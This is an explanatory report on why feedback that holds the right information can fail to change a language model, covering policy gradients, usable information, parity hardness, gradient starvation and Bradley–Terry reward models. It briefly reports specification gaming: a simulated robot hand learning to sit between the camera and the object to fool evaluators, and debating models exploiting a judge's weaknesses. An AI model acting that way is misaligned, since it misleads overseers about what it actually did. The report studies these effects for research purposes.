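# Why feedback that contains the right information can fail to change a model's behavior

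## The steps between a piece of feedback and a changed model

Feedback is one of the main ways developers shape large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A person or another model gives an answer a score, a correction, a written critique or a verdict, and the developers use it to make better answers more likely. This often works, but sometimes the model behaves as before even though the feedback contains what it needs. To explain such a case, one has to find where the content was lost between the evaluator and the model.

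### How feedback trains a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples one. These probabilities define a distribution over whole answers to a given prompt. Researchers call the model in training, viewed as this distribution, the *policy*. Its probabilities depend on its *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large model has billions of them. A *rollout* is one complete answer sampled from the policy during training.

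After first training a model on web text, developers have two broad ways to change its weights further. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they supply prompts with finished answers and adjust the weights to make each successive token of those answers more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own rollouts, each receives a number called the *reward*, and training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that fine-tuning gives the model a specific response to imitate token by token, while reinforcement learning works on whole responses and also includes examples of what to avoid.

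Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers each have a weakness that matters for feedback. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach. The player gets the result once per game and has to guess which moves decided it. The post compares fine-tuning to watching a grandmaster. Every move is instructive, but a novice seldom reaches the same positions, so they get little practice in recovering from their own mistakes.

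The reward can come from several sources. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the final answer with the known one. No such program exists for judging whether an email is tactful, so developers train a *reward model* to predict, as a single number, how good people would find an answer. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, and optimizing the policy against it. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established this pattern. By Lambert's account, its developers fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 examples, fitted the reward model on 33,000 prompts with ranked answers, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. During reinforcement learning, the reward model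 scores the rollouts, so what people knew when they compared answers affects the policy only through those scores.

Most of this training uses *policy gradient* methods. For a single rollout the update has the form

change in weights ∝ *A* × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the rollout, and π(*y* | *x*) the probability that the policy gives to *y*. The gradient, ∇ log π(*y* | *x*), is the direction in which to move the weights to make this rollout more likely. *A* is the *advantage*: in the simplest case, the rollout's reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. Suppose four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while the other three have −0.25 each and become less likely. Several of the methods that Lambert describes apply one advantage to every token in the rollout, good steps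 and bad steps alike.

Developers often add a *KL penalty*, a training term that penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting distribution. It protects the model's existing abilities but also limits how far any feedback can move the model. Developers often leave it out when training on problems with checkable answers.

### One mistake, reported four ways

Suppose a model has to solve 3(2*x* − 1) + 2 = 4*x* + 9 and writes:

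1. 6*x* − 3 + 2 = 4*x* + 9
2. 6*x* − 1 = 4*x* + 9
3. 2*x* − 1 = 9
4. 2*x* = 9 − 1 = 8
5. *x* = 4

Step 4 contains a sign error. To remove the −1, the model should have added 1 to both sides, which gives 2*x* = 10 and *x* = 5. Step 5 correctly halves the incorrect result of step 4. An evaluator could report this mistake in at least four ways.

| Form | What the evaluator produces | What it contains about the mistake |
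|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | The final answer is wrong |
| Step labels | Steps 1 to 3 positive, step 4 negative | The first mistake is in step 4 |
| Critique | "Step 4 subtracts 1 on the right. Add 1 to both sides, which gives 2*x* = 10." | Its place, its nature and the repair |
| Argument to a judge | The same text, addressed to a judge who then rules on the answer | Everything, for the judge; for the model, only the ruling |

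The score carries the least information of these. In a similar problem from Thinking Machines, the model learns that "21" is wrong, and training makes the whole rollout less likely. The model doesn't learn whether its mistake was in the order of operations or the arithmetic. Here the 0 penalizes steps 1 to 3 as much as step 4.

Several scores together can contain more information than one. If several rollouts share the first three steps, and those that add 1 at step 4 earn a reward while those that subtract 1 do not, the upward and downward pushes on the shared steps cancel. The remaining update comes from step 4 and the steps after it. This requires some rollouts to succeed. If the model makes the sign error every time, every reward is 0 and so is the average, which makes every advantage 0 and leaves the model unchanged even though all the scores are correct.

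Step labels show where a mistake is. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a model's mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and gathered 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They used the labels only up to the first wrong step, so for a faulty solution, the step labels add only the mistake's location to what a label on the outcome would show. They don't show how to fix the mistake, since a negative mark on step 4 would look the same if the model had dropped the *x* instead.

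It also matters which system is trained on the labels. Lightman and colleagues used them to train a reward model, which then picked the best of many sampled solutions. They deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. A label on step 4 can therefore improve the answer a user sees without changing that model. To rank whole solutions, they multiplied the step probabilities into one number. This is sensible for ranking, but using the product as a reward would discard the labelers' information about where the errors were.

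The critique can lose the most information because it contains the most. If the developers convert it into a reward, it becomes 0 again, the same number they would have given for a slip in step 2. If they give it to the model as text, nothing forces the model to use it, and the model may apologize and return *x* = 4. The model may also be unable to use the critique. One that mentions only a general rule about additive inverses is of very little help to a model that can't apply the rule. Still, *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves that, under suitable assumptions, learning from language feedback is no harder than learning from rewards alone. Experiments are needed to determine how far a particular language model meets those assumptions.

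An argument made to a judge affects the model less directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines a setup in which one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a judge weaker than the proposer sees the problem, the solution and the critic's contribution. The judge's verdict becomes the reward label, so the sentence about adding 1 to both sides has to persuade the judge. If the judge still rules the solution correct, the sign error is rewarded, which is worse than no feedback. If the critic succeeds, the argument is reduced to a verdict of "incorrect", which then works like any other score.

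Length limits can also cut out part of an argument before it reaches the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, reports that limits of up to 150 words kept the debating models from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. A critic can easily explain a sign error in 150 words, but the same limits could leave too little room to explain a subtler error, such as a gap in a long proof.

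### Three questions about a failure

A model may fail to learn from feedback because the feedback lacks the necessary information, because the model cannot extract it, or because the training procedure does not use it to change the model.

Whether the information is present depends on the signal and on what one wants to know. A single 0 does not contain the location of the sign error, so no learner can find it there, however intelligent. Whether the information can be extracted also depends on the learner. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted encrypted messages that contain all of an opponent's plans but are almost useless to someone without the computing power to decrypt them. They call what a limited learner can gain from a signal its usable information. The same critique may contain a lot of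 usable information for a large model and almost none for a small one.

A signal can pass both tests and still have almost no effect because of how the procedure turns it into an update. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can still make training extremely slow if it gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce. If a reward model gives the correct solution 0.51 and the one with the sign error 0.50, the ranking is right, but under the simple rule above the advantages are a hundredth of what they would be with scores of 1 and 0, and the update shrinks with them. The policy may be capable of learning step 4, and a few supervised examples might teach it.

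Each of these failures has a different remedy. If the feedback lacks the information, the evaluator needs to know more or the feedback needs a format that carries more detail. If the model cannot extract the information, plainer feedback or a stronger model may help. If the training procedure is at fault, the reward or the training method needs to change. Flat performance alone does not show which remedy to try.

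### Ruling out faulty feedback

A more ordinary explanation is that the feedback was bad. Evaluators miss errors, and sometimes they can't see what they need to judge. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The evaluators watched it in flat images, where a hand in front of the object looks much like a hand around it, and the policy learned to place the hand between the viewer and the object. They also cite work in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Failure to improve on such feedback is not evidence about a model's ability to learn, and the same is true when a critique wrongly places the sign error in step 2. Bad feedback is outside the scope of this report, but experimenters have to rule it out before they can attribute a failure to the learner.

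Researchers can separate bad feedback from a model's failure to use good feedback by giving the evaluator the answer key and then sorting the failures that remain. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do both in *Feedback Friction*. They show the model that writes the feedback the correct answer and, where one exists, a full worked solution, and they mask the final answer if it appears in the feedback. They attribute some of the remaining failures to feedback that was wrong, ambiguous or beside the point. They class others as resistance, where the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to incorporate it. The rest involve issues such as ambiguous problems and answers in the wrong format. The sorting is needed because even an evaluator with the key can miss the decisive mistake.

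The other way is to plant the error. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) have a second model damage a strong model's answers, for example by reversing a logical condition. Because they know what went wrong, they can produce feedback at three levels of detail: that the answer is wrong, what the problem is, or how to fix it. They also ask for a revision with no feedback. Without this control, they could wrongly attribute a fix to the feedback when the model would have found the error just by looking again.

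Planting an error in an answer does not always make the answer invalid. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the planted errors had invalidated 92.2 percent of the technical answers but only 59.4 percent of the creative-writing ones. The researchers based their main results on the technical prompts. Real user feedback can also be accurate but specific to one user. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the recipe should not change for everybody else. A model used as a filter classified only 47.9 percent of the user feedback as something that should apply to all future users with the same question. For the rest, it may be right for a general model to stay unchanged.

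### Within a conversation and in the weights

"Changed behavior" can also mean either a different answer within one conversation or a change to the model's weights. If a user types the critique of step 4 into the chat and the model replies that *x* = 5, the critique has changed the model's input but not its weights. In a fresh conversation without the critique, the model is as likely to make the sign error as it was before. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights, so their effects persist when the feedback is no longer in the context.

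Experiments on change within a conversation are easy to confuse with experiments on training, because both involve a model, some feedback and another attempt. Jiang and colleagues study change within a conversation. The model gets up to ten tries at a problem, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in the prompt, and no training takes place. If it keeps answering *x* = 4, it has failed to use the feedback in its prompt. That is poor evidence about how training on the same material would change it, and a success on the third try is equally poor evidence that the model will solve the next equation unaided.

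To make a correction last, developers have to turn the exchange into training material. They can fine-tune the model on the corrected solution, which preserves the correction. They can also give the original attempt a reward of 0, but then training doesn't use the text of the critique.

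## Information that is present but too hard for the learner to extract

Classical information theory measures what a signal would reveal to an observer with unlimited computing power, so it does not distinguish a critique a model can use from one it cannot.

### Shannon information and usable information

Suppose a solution contains one mistake, equally likely to be in any of four steps. In Shannon's information theory, the uncertainty about its location is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, equivalent to two yes-or-no questions. A correction that names the step removes all of this uncertainty, so the *mutual information* between the correction and the location (the uncertainty before the correction minus the uncertainty after) is 2 bits.

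Now suppose the evaluator adds random characters to the correction, encrypts it with RSA, a common encryption scheme, and publishes only the encryption key. The random characters prevent anyone from encrypting the four possible messages and comparing the results with the encrypted correction. The public key determines the private key, so an observer with unlimited time could still recover the message, and the mutual information remains 2 bits. A model that can't break RSA can do no better than give each step a probability of one quarter.

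Decrypting the message would help this model. Yet according to a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*, no computation on a signal can increase its mutual information with anything else: *I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*) for every function *t*. Xu and colleagues argue that this property suits the analysis of communication channels but not machine learning, where processing a signal often makes prediction easier.

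Their measure of usable information, *predictive V-information*, starts from *V*, the set of predictors that the learner can use. Each predictor turns a signal into probabilities for the possible values of *Y*, and its loss on a case is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. *H*_V(*Y*|*X*) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in *V* can achieve when it sees the signal, and *H*_V(*Y*) is the lowest it can achieve without the signal. The usable information is the difference:

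*I*_V(*X*→*Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y*|*X*)

For a learner that cannot decrypt the encrypted correction, both terms are 2 bits, so the usable information is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. When the correction is decrypted, the second term falls to 0 and the usable information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. Decryption has created usable information without adding Shannon information. An evaluator who spells out a terse correction may do the same, since the long version can help a learner that could not have derived it from the short one.

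If *V* contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. Enlarging *V* lowers the learner's uncertainty both with and without the signal, so a stronger learner does not always gain more from the signal. It may already predict well without it. The definition also requires that the learner be able to ignore the signal, which keeps usable information from being negative on average. It can still be negative for a single case, because a model may predict worse with a particular text than without it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) uses V-information to measure how much the text of Etsy listings reveals about an AI agent's decisions on them, and also uses the single-case version.

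To estimate these quantities, Frey and Ethayarajh fine-tune one language model with the text and another without it. They acknowledge that training a large model is not guaranteed to find the best predictor in *V*. If a network can represent the right predictor but training never finds it, V-information calculated over everything the network can represent would be high, yet the model would still fail to learn from the feedback. To capture this failure, *V* should contain only the predictors that the training method can reach.

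### A rule hidden in thirty bits

The standard example of this gap is *parity*. Someone secretly picks a subset of the positions 1 to 30. The learner sees random strings of 30 zeros and ones, each labeled 1 if the bits in the secret positions have an odd sum and 0 if the sum is even. It has to predict the labels of new strings.

There are 2³⁰ possible subsets, a little over a billion. Each label rules out about half of those that remain, which is the most that yes-or-no feedback can rule out on average, so about 30 labels are enough to single out the right one.

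A simple method, Gaussian elimination, can find the subset. It treats each example as an equation whose unknowns are 1 for positions in the subset and 0 for the others, and it tracks only whether each sum is odd (1) or even (0). With three bits, suppose the string 110 has the label 1, 011 has the label 1, and 111 has the label 0. The equations are *v*₁ + *v*₂ = 1, *v*₂ + *v*₃ = 1 and *v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ = 0. Subtracting the first from the third gives *v*₃ = 1. The second then gives *v*₂ = 0, and the first gives *v*₁ = 1, so the subset consists of positions 1 and 3.

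Random strings sometimes produce redundant equations, so the method needs slightly more than one example per bit. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) gives the number as *n* plus a term of order log *n* for strings of *n* bits. With 40 random examples of 30 bits, the chance that more than one subset still fits is below one in a thousand.

Neural networks do far worse. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer and ten hidden units per input bit, which is large enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as the strings grew longer. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than guessing within any reasonable time.

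The failure can look like learning if one checks only the training data. In an experiment by Abbe and Sandon, the inputs were images of a 13 × 13 grid with each square black or white at random. Each image was labeled by whether it had an odd or even number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers learned to label its 1,000 training images, but it did no better than chance on new ones. Gaussian elimination would have needed fewer than 200 images to find the rule.

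### Why the gradient barely depends on the right answer

Gradient training adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the average error. In a parity task, the label is whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Gradient training can learn this only if the direction depends on which subset is the right one, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that it hardly depends on the subset at all.

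Write the labels as +1 and −1, let *h*(*x*) be the true label of the string *x*, *p*(*x*) the network's output, and *g*(*x*) the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise that output. For the squared error, the average gradient is

E[*p*(*x*) *g*(*x*)] − E[*h*(*x*) *g*(*x*)]

where E is the average over all strings. Only the second term involves the labels. It measures how strongly the true rule correlates with each component of *g*, and everything that the network learns about the secret subset has to come through this correlation.

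Two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings and disagree on the other half, so their product averages to zero. Geometrically, the 2³⁰ parities are like perpendicular axes, and the correlation of *g* with one of them is its projection onto that axis. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared projections onto all the axes add up to no more than the squared length of *g*. The average squared projection is therefore at most 1/2³⁰ of that squared length. Hence

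Var ≤ *G*² / 2³⁰

where Var is the average squared distance between the gradient for one randomly chosen subset and the average gradient over all subsets, and *G*² is a bound on the average squared length of *g*. The proof makes no assumption about the network's architecture, so extra depth or width does not remove the problem.

Since this is a bound on a squared distance, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset can be about *G*/2¹⁵, or one part in 33,000. Training estimates the gradient from a sample, and with *N* examples the sampling error is roughly *G*/√*N*, so it takes about 2³⁰ examples to reduce the error to *G*/2¹⁵. Gaussian elimination gets the answer from 40 examples because it combines them exactly, whereas averaging them loses nearly all their information about the subset.

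A small signal at each point does not by itself prove that a whole training run must fail. The usual proofs assume that an adversary chooses tiny errors in the learner's gradients and that the parity is taken over a random subset of the bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) points out that these proofs do not explain why networks commonly fail on a particular parity known in advance, such as the parity of all the bits, in real training, where the errors are not adversarial.

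They prove that the failure occurs there too, for a standard network with one hidden layer, ordinary random starting weights, and gradient descent with a little random noise. For any fixed parity over a large enough set *S* of positions, the network's correlation with the true rule stays below e^(−|*S*|/18) with high probability, unless the number of steps or some other parameter is exponentially large in |*S*|. The theorem requires |*S*| to be at least 72 times a logarithm that grows with the network's width, the input length and the number of steps, which in ordinary settings means hundreds of bits, so for a parity of 30 bits the evidence of failure comes from experiments.

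### What the limit applies to

Gradient descent can learn parity under special conditions. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) construct starting weights that let a network trained on one example at a time carry out any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. These weights do not depend on the secret subset, and the construction tolerates some noise.

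This result requires training on one example at a time. The gradient from one example depends on that example's bits, so the network can store them in its weights and combine them later. A large batch blends many examples and leaves little more than average correlations. The lower bound that Abbe and Sandon prove for noisy gradient descent depends on 1/*m* + *C*, where *m* is the batch size and *C* is the average squared correlation between two randomly drawn rules. For parities over *n* bits, *C* is 2⁻ⁿ. With very large batches the sum is tiny and the bound keeps the error close to one half, but with *m* = 1 it rules nothing out. The result has little practical use because developers don't train language models from such purpose-built weights, but it does show that gradient descent itself is not the obstacle.

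The choice of training inputs also matters. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) describes a test of a recurrent network, which reads a string one bit at a time. The network failed to learn parity from 100,000 random 50-bit strings, but succeeded with the same number of strings of 1 to 50 bits. The short strings offer an easier version of the rule to start from.

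Their own experiments included wrong labels, and on 100-bit strings, learning suffered when more than 5 percent of the labels were wrong. Wrong labels are also a problem for Gaussian elimination, and Abbe and Sandon note that noisy labels can make parity hard for any algorithm. The contrast between 40 examples and a billion therefore assumes an evaluator who never makes mistakes, and all human evaluators make some.

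The limit applies when the labels cover only the final outcome, the inputs are uniformly random, the rule correlates with almost nothing the network initially computes, and training follows averaged gradients from ordinary starting weights. Changing one of these conditions can make the task learnable. The change most relevant to feedback is labeling more than the final outcome.

### Labels on intermediate sums

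Suppose a network must learn the parity of a secret subset of 16 bits in a 32-bit string. The evaluator labels the parity of each pair of neighboring secret bits, then of each group of four, each group of eight, and the whole subset. This gives 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 labels per string, each of which depends on only two input bits or two earlier labels. To learn the first label, the network has to find one pair among 496, instead of one subset among about 600 million. For pairs, the bound on the useful part of the gradient has 496 in the denominator.

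These labels are redundant in Shannon's sense, because they follow from the string and the subset, and a few dozen final labels already determine the subset. They still help because the evaluator has done part of the computation for the learner, as with the decrypted correction. However, the evaluator has to know the subset to provide them.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) prove in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that, with intermediate labels, a simple recurrent network learns parity in a number of updates that grows only polynomially with the length of the string. In training, the network receives the true intermediate values, a practice called *teacher forcing*, but in use it has to rely on the values it computes itself. They also show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps, so 15 steps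 with an error rate of 0.1 percent each give a wrong answer at most 1.5 percent of the time.

The researchers also trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. It was the size of BERT-base, an early language model. At 32 bits, it learned nothing from final labels in over two million training steps, but it learned the task easily with intermediate labels.

Wies and colleagues extend the theorem from parity to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, showing that a network can learn any of them with enough intermediate labels. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any efficient algorithm to learn from final labels alone, unlike parity, which Gaussian elimination can learn. They leave open how few intermediate labels would be enough.

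*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update with teacher forcing. The network's design makes this easier, because one part already computes the parity of a pair and training only has to find which positions to combine. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent with step-by-step labels also trains a one-layer transformer to solve parity over a whole string.

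Kim and Suzuki also ran experiments with 64-bit strings, a secret subset of 32 bits and 100,000 examples. The model trained only on final labels stalled at chance almost at once, while the model trained with teacher forcing solved the task. Another model received labels on the intermediate values but had to build each step on its own earlier outputs. Its error on the intermediate steps fell considerably, but its final answers stayed at chance because the last parity is unpredictable until every level below it is right. Someone who measured only final accuracy would have concluded that the feedback had no effect. The same model succeeded once they added a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones produced informative outputs.

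Labels for intermediate steps also help when the inputs are images instead of bit strings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, with the parity of the slopes as the label. Trained on this label alone, the network succeeded with one or two images but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 steps. When the slope in each image was also labeled, 2,500 steps were enough. Recognizing a slope and computing the parity of three values are both easy, so the combination made the final label so uninformative for training.

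### When an easy feature fits the labels first

In the parity problem, the useful part of the gradient is tiny from the start. In other problems it can start out large and shrink during training, an effect known as *gradient starvation*. This happens when an easy feature and a harder one both predict the labels. The network learns the easy feature first, and once that feature fits the labels, little error remains to make the network learn the harder one.

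Suppose developers train a network to tell right solutions from wrong ones. In their data, every wrong solution contains a sign error and also happens to be short. Length is easy to detect and sign errors are hard. With the logistic loss, a standard choice for such tasks, the push from each example is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^*m*)

where *m*, the margin, measures how strongly the network already favors the correct label. At the start *m* is 0 and the factor is 0.5. If the network learns to use length and this raises the margin to 5, the factor drops to 0.0067. The push towards detecting sign errors is then about 75 times weaker than at the start, although the labels are correct and the network has not yet learned to find a single sign error.

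This failure is easy to miss because accuracy is high on any data that resemble the training set. It shows up when the network accepts a long solution that contains a sign error. Adding such solutions to the training data helps, because for a network that relies on length, their margin is −5 and the factor is 0.993, close to the maximum. But if only one in 10,000 examples is of this kind, it contributes far less to the average update than all the others combined, even though each of those contributes little. Reinforcement learning has a related problem when rewards barely differ among the answers a policy is likely to give.

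### How far the results carry over to large pretrained models

Few real tasks resemble parity. Abbe and Sandon expect that the labels people care about in images and sounds correlate with simple features that a network can learn early. The objects in a picture correlate with whether the scene is outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. Pretrained language models also start with many more useful features than a random network, so the theorems set no numerical limit on what such a model can learn from human feedback. The theorems also concern learning through changes to the weights, whereas a model that sees 40 labeled strings in its prompt may write a program for Gaussian elimination.

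Pretraining can also supply the intermediate steps that the feedback lacks. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to compute the parity of all the bits in a 50-bit string. A quarter of the training answers gave the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the final result. After about ten million training sequences, the model's most likely answer was still a guess without the steps, which was right half the time. But when the researchers sampled from the model, about a quarter of its answers included the steps, and those answers were correct.

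Reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer alone then raised accuracy to 100 percent almost immediately, because rewarding correct answers made long answers more common. For example, if long answers make up 25 percent of the samples and are always right, and short ones are right half the time, long answers make up 40 percent of the correct samples. A model retrained on its correct samples will write long answers 40 percent of the time, and 57 percent after another round. The reward contained no information about the intermediate steps, but none was needed because the policy could already produce them. When reinforcement learning began too early in training, however, the answers grew longer but did not always become correct. Tsilivis and colleagues report the same pattern in Llama models that they fine-tuned on short and long solutions to mathematics problems.

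Pretraining does not help if the model almost never produces the necessary steps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 1B, a small pretrained language model, on a chain of 16 parities in which each result depends on the one before. A random attempt has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting the whole chain right. The model was fine-tuned on 1,024 complete solutions and then trained with reinforcement learning. Its reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for an answer in the right format.

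The model did learn the task in fewer than 700 iterations when the researchers gave it most of a correct solution to complete and shortened the given part as it improved. When only the last step is left, even a guess succeeds about half the time. The complete solutions used in fine-tuning had also contained every intermediate value, but having these values was not enough without either more examples or a way to learn one step at a time.

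On ordinary mathematics problems, the same method improved base models, which have only been pretrained on text. Amani and colleagues found that neither their method nor standard reinforcement learning helped models already tuned to follow instructions, or models whose pretraining had covered most of the problem types. Revealing part of a solution helps a model reach steps it would rarely find on its own, and these models had few such steps left to find.

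## What is lost when a judgement becomes a score

In the parity experiments, each label was a fact about the input. Human feedback usually starts as an opinion with reasons behind it, and most of that detail disappears before training begins.

### From reasons to a recorded choice

Suppose an evaluator compares two solutions to the equation 3(2*x* − 1) + 2 = 4*x* + 9. Solution A makes the sign error in step 4 and ends at *x* = 4. Solution B is correct. The evaluator finds the error, works out how to fix it, and prefers B. A standard preference dataset keeps only the prompt, the two solutions and the choice of B.

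Other mistakes would have produced the same choice. A solution that wrongly expands 3(2*x* − 1) to 6*x* − 1 and makes no sign error also ends at *x* = 4, and the evaluator would again choose B. The evaluator might even have missed the mistake and chosen B for its layout.

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and only if both were equally likely to win. If one answer was 90 percent likely to win, the choice carries 0.47 bits on average. *STRIDE* (2026) applies the same limit to right-or-wrong rewards. Such a reward cannot give more information about the correct reasoning than its own entropy, which is at most one bit. Finding the faulty step among four equally likely ones takes two bits, more than one such reward can provide.

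The dataset still contains the text of both solutions, so dropping the evaluator's reasons does little harm if the learner can check the algebra itself, but much more if it can't.

Developers then fit a reward model to the choices, usually with the *Bradley–Terry* model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

Here *r* is the score the reward model gives an answer. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If two thirds of evaluators prefer B, the best-fitting gap *r*(B) − *r*(A) is log 2, or about 0.69. If 90 percent prefer B, it is log 9, or about 2.2. The model's predictions depend only on these gaps, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change them.

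The fit can give the same scores to situations that a developer might want to tell apart. A score gap of 0.69 can mean that every evaluator slightly favors B, or that two thirds strongly favor B and the rest strongly favor A.

### How many bits reach the policy

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post by John Schulman and others at the company, estimates how much a policy-gradient update can reveal about the reward function. Once the policy has produced a rollout, the gradient in the update is the same whatever the reward function is, so only the advantage depends on the reward. By the data-processing inequality,

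*I*(update; reward function) ≤ *H*(advantage)

where *H* is the entropy. If the advantage can take *B* distinguishable values, the update carries at most log₂ *B* bits, regardless of the size of the model or the length of the rollout. For a right-or-wrong reward, that is about one bit. Supervised fine-tuning provides an amount of information that grows with the number of tokens, so for rollouts of thousands of tokens, Thinking Machines estimates that reinforcement learning absorbs roughly a thousand times less per token.

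In one of the company's experiments, researchers trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, or 320,000 bits at one bit per rollout. They trained only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, and left the original weights unchanged. Training even the smallest adapter, with 3 million weights, worked as well as training the whole model. This agrees with the estimate but does not measure how much the model absorbed, because the adapter could have stored about 6 million bits at two bits per weight, a capacity that the post takes from earlier work.

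The reward can carry far less than one bit. If the policy solves a problem 1 percent of the time, a right-or-wrong reward carries 0.08 bits on average, and none if the policy never solves it. The bit count also doesn't measure the size of the updates, and if they are small, even a reward that ranks answers correctly can train a policy very slowly. Thinking Machines notes, though, that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. A model also trained to predict its observations could learn more from each rollout.

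Reinforcement learning can nevertheless improve a language model greatly within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that presents its argument as speculative, argues that this is because all the information in the reward is relevant to the task. Most of the information in fine-tuning is irrelevant, since most tokens in a solution have little bearing on whether it is right. A few relevant bits are enough if the pretrained model is already close to the desired behavior. The parity model of Tsilivis and colleagues, which only had to write out its steps more often, fits this account. According to the post, the number of bits still limits what reinforcement learning can teach from scratch, such as a language.

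### What pooling many comparisons adds

A reward model's score draws on what the model learned from thousands of comparisons and, before that, from pretraining text. If some pairs differ in a sign error, others in a wrong expansion and others only in layout, the model can learn that errors matter more than layout, although no single choice shows this. Scores can also take many values, and with 256 distinguishable values, one score could carry up to eight bits.

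However, pooling cannot create information about the evaluators. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) applies the data-processing inequality here too. Fitting a reward model can only lose information from the preference data, and sampling new rollouts adds none. Developers could train the policy directly on the preferences, but fitting a reward model first may still help. The paper's hypothesis, for which it gives theoretical and experimental evidence, is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one, so a good reward model is easier to learn from the comparisons than a good policy. If so, the reward model makes the information more usable without adding to it, as decryption did for the encrypted correction.

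The policy gets only a number from the reward model, no matter how much the reward model has learned. The exception is when developers use a method that keeps the feedback as text.

### Preferences that no score can fit

Pooling causes another problem when evaluators disagree. Suppose three evaluators rank three correct explanations of the equation: a terse one (T), one that shows every step (S) and one that uses a graph (G).

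| Evaluator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | S | G |
| 2 | S | G | T |
| 3 | G | T | S |

T beats S by two votes to one, S beats G by two to one, and G beats T by two to one. Each evaluator is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, known as a *Condorcet cycle*. To fit them, the Bradley–Terry scores would have to satisfy

*r*(T) − *r*(S) = log 2, *r*(S) − *r*(G) = log 2, *r*(G) − *r*(T) = log 2.

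Adding the three equations gives 0 on the left and 3 log 2, about 2.08, on the right, so no scores can satisfy them. The best fit gives all three explanations the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. The policy then learns nothing about these preferences, and collecting more comparisons from the same evaluators would not help.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate this failure from the loss that occurs when a reward model overlooks relevant differences. A typical reward model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and computes the score from that list. Answers with the same representation must get the same score. For a given pair of answers, let *p* be the true share of evaluators who prefer one to the other, *q* the average of this share over all pairs that look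 the same in the representation, and σ(Δ*r*) the share that the scores predict. Then

excess loss = average KL(*p* ‖ *q*) + average KL(*q* ‖ σ(Δ*r*))

The excess loss is how much worse the reward model predicts preferences than a predictor that knew every *p*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The divergence between *p* and *q* is the *embedding loss*, which comes from differences that the representation discards. The divergence between *q* and the prediction is the *agreement cost*, which comes from preferences that the representation keeps but the scores do not match.

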